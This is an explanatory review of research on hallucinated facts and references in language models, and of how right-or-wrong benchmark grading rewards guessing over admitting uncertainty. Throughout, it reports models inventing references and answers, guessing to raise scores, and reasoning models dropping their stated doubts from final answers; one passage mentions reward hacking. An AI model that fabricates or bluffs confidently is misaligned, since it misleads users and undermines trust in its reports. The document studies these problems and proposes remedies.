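Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They built the training data from facts in the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By varying how often facts repeated among 10,000 training examples, they moved the singleton rate from 0 to 100%. As it increased, the share of false statements that the models generated rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

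A perfectly calibrated model would have produced about twice as many falsehoods. But the bigram models' miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, and under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less.

Miao and Kearns next trained small language models further on made-up biographies, each with seven attributes such as a birth date, a college and an employer. They used two versions each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower.

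Miao and Kearns also tested the other half of the theory by changing the calibration while keeping the singleton rate the same. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those facts. With a singleton rate of 27.65%, this cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a specific fact held steady, although with ordinary training it would have kept improving slowly. They suggest that the model shifted probability towards facts it had learned well, and so sampled less often from the uncertain ones. As a side effect, the model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

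The 40% figure does not hold for GPT-2, which has the same basic design as most current chatbots. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%. The theory does not predict that timing matters, or that its effect reverses between designs. Miao and Kearns also found that the size of the effects varied too much between models to fit one formula, so they defend only the general relationship.

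That relationship is fairly convincing for simple facts and small models, but the experiments are not an entirely independent check. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match Kalai's and Vempala's initials and affiliations.

### Citation counts and real references

Outside researchers can rarely count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training data. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) used a paper's citation count as a substitute. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without a search tool, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. The prompt required a fixed format and ruled out explanations, which made it hard for the model to decline, though it could leave individual fields blank.

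Niimi looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar and found that 15 were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, the generated details were closer to the true ones when the paper had more citations, with a correlation of 0.75 between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word.

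Niimi also split the references at the median of 818 citations and scored each from 0 (invented) to 2 (entirely correct). The more cited half averaged 1.245 and the less cited half 0.725, but the invented references probably account for most of this gap. A nonexistent paper has no citations, so all 17 invented references presumably fell into the less cited half and lowered its average. If they did, the real papers averaged about 1.2 in the more cited half and 1.1 in the less cited half.

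An extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), breaks the results down by bibliographic field. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right even for papers with relatively few citations, but got journals, volumes and page numbers right only for papers with far more. For "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", for example, it gave the correct title and first author but made up the co-authors and page numbers. This pattern fits the distinction between predictable and arbitrary details.

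Publication years fit this pattern less well. The extended version reports that GPT-4.1 had barely learned them, even though almost every citation includes a year and there are few plausible values. One reason could be that many computer science papers have different years for the preprint and the conference paper. The first version listed the year among the details the model tended to get right, so this finding needs a larger test.

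Niimi's results favour the capacity explanation over the singleton one. His statistical fit puts the midpoint between poor and near-perfect recall at roughly 100 citations. A paper with 100 citations appears in 100 reference lists, and GPT-4.1's training data probably included more than one of them. The singleton bound does not explain why a model would get such a paper wrong. Page numbers could still be rarer than the papers themselves, because many reference lists in computer science leave them out. The experiment also covers only one model, one field and one prompt, and famous papers differ from obscure ones in ways other than how often they appear in training data.

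### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers only calibrated base models, a narrower claim than the title suggests, and Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. By the first bound, any language model that never errs must have a large δ, so it must be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants a correct reference.

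Even for base models, the result depends on assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) separates the 2023 theorem's claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from its claim that the hallucination rate is close to the probability of unseen facts. Both claims require false statements to far outnumber true ones, and by a much wider margin if unseen statements are not assumed to be equally probable on average. References probably violate that assumption, since another article by a prolific team in its usual journal is far more likely than a random combination of names and titles.

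Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli take the opposite view in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), arguing that no computable model can avoid hallucinating. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a version of the argument with proofs, using diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible inputs the same way. They then define the right answers so that the answer to input 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to input 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input.

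Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many inputs. Their printed proof has a slip, because it matches input k with model number k mod (k+1), which always equals k, so each model comes up only once. The claim is still true, and the proof can be repaired by using a sequence that returns to every model infinitely often. They also use the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

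Much of this dispute is about definitions, and the theorems do not contradict each other. In the diagonal argument, every output that differs from the defined truth is a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, which is why their simple system avoids error.

Kalai and colleagues' definition is more useful for references, because a chatbot that declines to name a paper does not put a nonexistent one into a bibliography. The diagonal argument also shows only that each model would fail on some possible truth. It gives no reason to think that the actual record of publications is such a truth, or that failures would be common. Checking whether a paper exists is also nothing like the halting problem, since a database lookup usually settles it.

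Mohsin and colleagues' argument about memory is more relevant. A model of finite size cannot store unlimited arbitrary detail, so it has to compress what it learns and loses some of it. That limits how many references the model can recall, but it does not force the model to invent the rest. Post-training could teach it to abstain when its recall is unreliable, although most tests developers use give no credit for abstaining.

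## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training corrects some of the errors that pretraining leaves. Kalai and colleagues note, for instance, that it makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It has been less effective at stopping models from inventing facts. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek's model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

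Kalai and colleagues explain why language models guess by comparing them to students taking an exam. A student who doesn't know an answer can leave the question blank and get nothing, or guess and perhaps get a mark. Students' bluffs on written exams tend to be specific, such as "September 30" from someone who knows only that the event happened in autumn. Outside school, people learn that admitting uncertainty is often useful. But developers judge language models mainly by exams, so the models are always in "test-taking" mode.

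### Why abstaining never gets the best score

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". In the formal version, each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A grader is binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, gives at least one response a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. The test-taker knows the grading is binary but not which responses earn the point, so its beliefs are a probability distribution over possible binary graders.

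Observation 1 in Kalai and colleagues' preprint is that, whatever the test-taker believes, an abstention never has the highest expected score. The proof is short:

1. An abstention scores 0 under every binary grader, so its expected score is 0.
2. Every binary grader gives a point to at least one response that is not an abstention. The probabilities that each of these responses is correct therefore add up to at least 1.
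3. There are finitely many of them, so at least one has a probability above 0.
4. The expected score of a response is its probability of being correct, so this response beats every abstention.

Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday can guess any date and score 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero they would get for saying "I don't know."

The proof, which Kalai and colleagues call trivial, shows only which response maximises the score, not that any model gives that response. It also assumes that a correct answer exists. If a user asks for a trial that nobody ever ran, no reference can earn the point, so inventing one scores the same as abstaining. But a model can rarely rule out that the trial exists, and any chance that it does gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining.

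### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. The grader sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while minimizing wrong answers. Even so, accuracy is often the headline figure.

In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on this test:

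| Response | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

For the version in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues similarly compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, with and without stating the scoring rule. When the rule wasn't stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and abstained on 2.6%. They then told both models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%.

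When GPT-5-mini gave the guesses it had been withholding, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so more than nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong. A user who wanted reliable facts would have been much better off with the model with the lower accuracy.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two rank models on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Together, the four leaderboards use ten benchmarks.

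| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The correct multiple-choice option | None |
| BBH | The correct option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| IFEval | Following the instructions in the prompt | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes the tests | None |
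| Humanity's Last Exam | The correct option or an equivalent answer | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading, though IFEval combines several right-or-wrong checks into one score. The exception, WildBench, uses real conversations between users and chatbots and may still reward guessing. Under its grading instructions, a response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' reading of the instructions, and they did not test how WildBench's grader scores abstentions.

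Several of the benchmarks also use language models to judge whether an answer is correct. These models sometimes grade long, wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

Humanity's Last Exam separately reports calibration error, but this is a poor substitute for counting hallucinations, because a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence in every answer would have a perfect calibration score.

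The review covers prominent benchmarks, not a representative sample. HELM's full collection has hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know". One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks which of them probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that there is no way to know. None of the ten benchmarks was designed to test references, so if they contribute to hallucinated citations, they do so by encouraging models to guess in general.

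### From a grading rule to a model's behaviour

A benchmark score does not change a model by itself. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The incentive argument therefore depends on scores influencing how developers build models, and the evidence that they do is weaker than the evidence about grading.

The most obvious way is through selection, in which developers compare many versions of a model and keep those that score well. Kalai and colleagues state that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, but they give no records of such decisions. They do show that developers care about these benchmarks. For example, Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The claim that developers have rejected more cautious models because of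 their scores is an inference, and OpenAI did release GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four models, to show the choice a developer would face. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

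| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Errors without check | Errors with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But accuracy fell for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for every model. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, though it doesn't show how often developers act on it.

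Training can also reward guessing more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, even a wild guess occasionally earns a reward, while an abstention never does. The logic of Observation 1 then applies to training too. Kalai and colleagues neither train a model to demonstrate this nor report what rewards OpenAI uses.

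The preprint reproduces OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. Something in post-training evidently caused this, but the plots cannot show whether binary grading was responsible or when GPT-4 would have abstained. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the plots are best treated as historical evidence.

However, OpenAI found earlier that o1-mini and o1-preview, which it had designed to reason for longer before answering, left more SimpleQA questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did. OpenAI suggested that the models may use their reasoning to recognise when they do not know something. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, attempted nearly every question. Abstention rates have risen and fallen while most benchmarks kept the same grading, so other choices in training must matter a great deal.

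Human preferences may reward confidence too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and pick the one they prefer, and training makes responses like it more likely. If one response gives a complete reference and the other reads "I don't know of any," a rater who does not look the reference up may well prefer the first. The model would then learn to supply references whether or not they exist.

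This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not test it, and they list human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues go further, stating in a diagram that binary grading causes overconfidence and "reward hacking" in training from human feedback, but the diagram gives no evidence for this. Reward hacking means that the model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Human preference also differs from binary grading, because a rater can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a reference that turns out to be fake. How much this training encourages models to make things up depends on what raters notice and whether they check.

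### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If this confidence target is *t*, a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes *t* the break-even point. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

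p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive when *p* is greater than *t* and negative when it is less, so answering is better than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

Take a model that is 30% sure of a reference. Its average score for giving the reference depends on the target as follows.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
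|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%. The version in *Nature* gives the correct figure of 3.

Graders can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention, giving 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. At a target of 0.75, the model would score an expected 0.3 points for giving the doubtful reference and a guaranteed 0.75 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their experiments because they consider it easier to understand.

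India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also penalized wrong answers when testing language models, but usually without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty, an approach they call an "open rubric".

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which may be harmless in casual conversation but dangerous in a hospital that uses birthdays to match patients to treatments. The notes also describe an Anthropic evaluation that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under that scoring, answering beats abstaining on average only when the answer is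 more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold would be too low for the hospital and perhaps too high for someone who wants leads to check in a library.

When the penalty is hidden, developers also have to choose between accuracy and caution without knowing how much each counts. When the question states the target, one model can do well at every target by changing how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model answers when its confidence is above the target and abstains when it is below (the preprint mistakenly states the reverse). In the example above, it would give the reference at a target of 0.25 and withhold it at 0.5.

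Behavioural calibration is easier to check than the accuracy of a model's numerical confidence estimates. An auditor can ask the same questions at several confidence targets and compare the rates of correct and wrong answers.

### What happened when the question stated the stakes

Kalai and colleagues repeated their test of the four models with the scoring rule added to each question, and all four abstained more as the target rose. Claude Opus 4.5 held back some answers by default. Its accuracy was 37% on the plain questions and 46% when the instructions told it to guess.

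The consistency check raised every model's average score when the target was 0.5, which is equivalent to losing a point for each error. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55, GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30, Grok 4 from 0.22 to 0.26 and Claude from 0.14 to 0.17. A developer using these scores would have a reason to adopt the check.

The check also raised scores by one or two percentage points when there was no penalty. Kalai and colleagues present this as evidence that open rubrics favour the check at every setting, but they changed the procedure for this condition. Because the instructions ruled out abstaining, a model whose two answers disagreed picked the better one instead of abstaining. The improvement at zero penalty is therefore evidence for choosing between two attempts. The original check would presumably still have lowered accuracy.

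At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models had average scores below zero without the check, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models responded to the stated stakes, but not nearly enough. Stating a target reveals when a model isn't behaviourally calibrated, but evidently doesn't make it calibrated.

### Why Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks

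Tests that penalise hallucination already exist, but according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, they "have struggled to gain traction". Kalai and colleagues quote the Index and argue that adding more such tests would achieve little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" contrasts hallucination with the habit of starting too many responses with "Certainly". One test would be enough to fix that habit, because dropping the word barely affects a model's other scores. Abstaining, however, lowers a model's score on every benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong.

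Suppose a model is 30% sure of its answer on a tenth of the questions in each of ten benchmarks. If it abstains on those questions, it loses 3 percentage points on every benchmark. If a developer averages the ten results with one hallucination test, the model's score on that test would have to rise by more than 30 points for abstaining to improve the average. Adding confidence targets to the ten benchmarks would remove the conflict, because abstaining on those questions would then raise the model's benchmark scores.

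Better accuracy would not entirely remove the conflict. In the announcement, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for hallucination. But some questions, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, have no answer that a model could find, and it can avoid error on those only by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues add that abstaining does not require a large model. A model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that can read a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

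They argue that Observation 1 also holds for models that look things up, because it does not depend on how a model arrives at its answer. A model has no need to guess when a search finds the right paper, but when the search finds nothing convincing, binary grading still gives an invented reference some chance of a point and an abstention none. Search also does little to prevent mistakes that don't come from missing information, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

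For references, search probably matters more than this argument suggests. Most real papers are in some database, and a model that finds the right record no longer has to rely on a 30% guess. The incentive to guess remains for the requests that search handles worst, such as those for obscure papers with poor records or for evidence about a claim nobody has studied. If nobody has studied the claim, search may still return several papers on related subjects, with suitable authors and journals. A model that tends to answer rather than report that it found nothing can combine their details into a convincing false reference.

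## Objections to the incentive argument and attempts to reward admitted uncertainty

Most objections to Kalai and colleagues' argument are to their remedy, which developers may not want and models may be unable to respond to. Another is to their account of the cause, since the benchmarks they blame hardly ever require references.

### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

In September 2025, Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* that people may abandon a chatbot that often says it does not know. If so, a company that taught its model to abstain could lose customers to a competitor whose model always answers, however benchmarks were scored. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, similarly says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which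 is the same as truth.

Research on users gives Xing limited support. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people relied too heavily on confident wrong answers, and adjusted their reliance when a model expressed uncertainty. It also cites an analysis of app-store reviews in which users complained about confident errors and invented sources. In the paper's own study, 193 people took part in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations and then rated the chatbots from −1 to 1. The average was 0.34 for factual accuracy, but only 0.18 for whether the sources were verifiable and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. People therefore seem to mind false confidence, at least when they are looking for it. This research doesn't show whether they would keep using a model that declined a third of their questions.

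The best reply to Xing is that a model can abstain without simply refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. If asked for a trial, it could name a research group that works on the topic and add that it cannot confirm any particular paper. Developers could also continue to allow guessing where it is useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued for this when it launched a benchmark that penalises errors. It said that models should never make up facts, but that attempting a new software feature can be worthwhile even if it might not work.

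Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt that developers will change, but it does not count against the explanation of why models guess. If anything, it adds another incentive to guess, which new benchmark rules would not remove.

### Penalties that did not stop the guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) notes that the SimpleQA paper had already suggested penalising wrong answers in 2024, and models kept guessing. Kalai and colleagues reply that earlier penalties appeared in specialised hallucination tests and were rarely stated in the prompts.

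Some newer tests tell models about penalties for wrong answers, with discouraging results. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives models that handle both images and text two sets of instructions. The lenient version gives 3 points for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong answer, and tells the model to answer only if it is more than 25% confident. The strict version gives 1 point, takes away 4, and sets the threshold at 80%. On 644 text questions, the 30-billion-parameter version of the open model InternVL3.5 answered 100% under the lenient rule and 99.8% under the strict one. A slightly larger version answered 99.2% and 98.4%.

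Both models got about 82% of their answers right under the strict rule, so answering almost everything still earned them a small positive score. But since almost a fifth of their answers were wrong, they are unlikely to have been more than 80% confident in nearly all of them unless their confidence was poorly calibrated.

A model could abstain more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises and still answer many questions that it is likely to get wrong, so more frequent abstention would not show that it follows the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models under stated scoring rules, makes this distinction in its title.

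The objection therefore has some force. Writing the penalty into the question is easy, but a model that was never trained with such a penalty may not adjust its answers to it. In Kalai and colleagues' own tests, four leading models scored below zero at the higher confidence targets, which is consistent with this concern.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

No penalty will help if a model cannot tell which of its answers are doubtful. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about this in *AbstentionBench*, writing of models' "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty".

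Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion, or have no known answer. A language model judges whether each response is an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample the researchers labelled by hand. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. A model that always abstained would get perfect recall, so the researchers also report precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. *TIAR* (2026), a later attempt to train models to abstain, combines the two in its main measure.

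Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all now old, and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models' final answers often left out doubts that appeared in their written reasoning.

That last detail weakens the pessimistic view, since a model that writes down its doubts has detected a possible problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. GPT-4 gave a similar signal about references in 2023, when its answers about who wrote an invented paper were inconsistent.

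Results for recent models are less encouraging. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. It then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. A model that knows the subject should abstain far more often after this change, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra.

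The models differed much more in their general readiness to answer. With the correct option present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 0.2% and 0% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and Astra on 63%. Abstention mostly reflected how cautious a model was overall, and only slightly whether a right answer was available. The test may be too hard on the models, though, because Arctic science is a specialised subject and removing the correct option makes no difference to a model that would not have recognised it.

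Models probably have some usable information about whether their answers are likely to be correct, but less than an ideal test-taker would, and they do not use all of it. Better rewards could more easily improve how models use this information than increase how much of it they have.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a different reward in training. Their model gives an answer and then states its confidence, *q*, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is:

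reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950 to judge predictions.

Suppose a model is considering a reference that has a 30% chance of being right.

- If it honestly states a confidence of 0.3, it earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong. The average is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09.
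- If it bluffs with a confidence of 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27.
- Under binary grading it would average 0.3 either way, so bluffing would cost nothing.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when the model states its true confidence, which leaves p². Since p² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that some other bounded penalties would work too. A logarithmic penalty fails because it grows without limit, so a model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

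The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one with a binary reward and the other with the new reward. Both copies trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested both copies on similar questions and on six unrelated datasets, including SimpleQA and school mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

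| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The model trained with the binary reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed complete certainty about every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

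Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty, but most came from the reward. When the researchers had the binary-trained model write the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Results were similar for training on mathematics, where the model with the new reward had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the binary-trained model.

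The new reward made the model's stated confidence more accurate but did not reduce its error rate on familiar questions. Abstaining is still never the best choice under this reward, because "I don't know" with zero confidence earns 0, while even a wild guess with accurately stated confidence earns slightly more. Software or a person would have to act on the stated confidence to keep a doubtful reference out of a bibliography. The calibration error on unfamiliar questions was also still large, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

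Rewarding calibration alone is a mistake. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 9.3% to 0% when the reward consisted only of a Brier or logarithmic penalty. Its calibration error was close to zero because its answers were always wrong and it reported almost no confidence in them. Adding a reward for correctness to the logarithmic penalty raised accuracy to 18.1%, even though Damani and colleagues' proof does not cover that combination.

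The balance between the two terms also matters. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest answer with probability p of being right would earn p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. The model would then do better to give up on such questions. A reward labelled "Brier-2" in the same paper, which appears to use this doubled penalty, left accuracy at 6.7%.

### Training models to abstain

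A more direct method is to give separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer using a closely related reward to train a model for release. The training includes factual questions the model can answer and questions it cannot, so that it does not learn to abstain on everything. This training makes up about 3% of the reinforcement learning, and according to the report, the model learned to abstain selectively.

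*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. If so, abstention rates partly reflect a setting that developers can adjust. The range from 0% to 63% on the Arctic questions also suggests this. Getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder. The Beam developers report accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single score can hide whether a model does well by answering correctly or by abstaining.

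### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

They used AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. In one, the model must give the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models cannot search and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

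The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partially correct answers count as zero. This is the same as a confidence target of 0.5, though Jackson and colleagues' prompt asks only for confidence in general. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. This rate is unrelated to the fabrication rate for references.

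At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores have since improved a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of the test, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Earlier in the year, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the leader, the best accuracy was 57%. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the progress is real, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

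Most of Fable 5.2's lead comes from its higher accuracy. Its accuracy was 79% and its score was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and abstained or was partially correct on the other 9%. When it didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Neither has one of the top three scores, so their accuracy can be at most about 66%.

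Which of these models is better depends on the penalty. At a confidence target of 0.9, where each wrong answer loses 9 points, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 a score of about −29, and the Gemini models would almost certainly beat it. Fable 5.2 might answer more cautiously if the prompt stated that penalty. The hallucination rate alone is also a poor guide, because the model that ranks third on it is LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions.

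### How far the new scoring has spread

Artificial Analysis has gone further and included hallucination in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. In version 4, accuracy and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience each counted for 6.25% of the index, VentureBeat reported. In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the balance has moved back towards accuracy.

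Even so, the index now discourages wild guesses on this test. For example, a model might get half the questions right, get a fifth wrong and skip the rest. Under the published formulas, answering one more question would raise its overall score only if the answer were more than 62.5% likely to be right.

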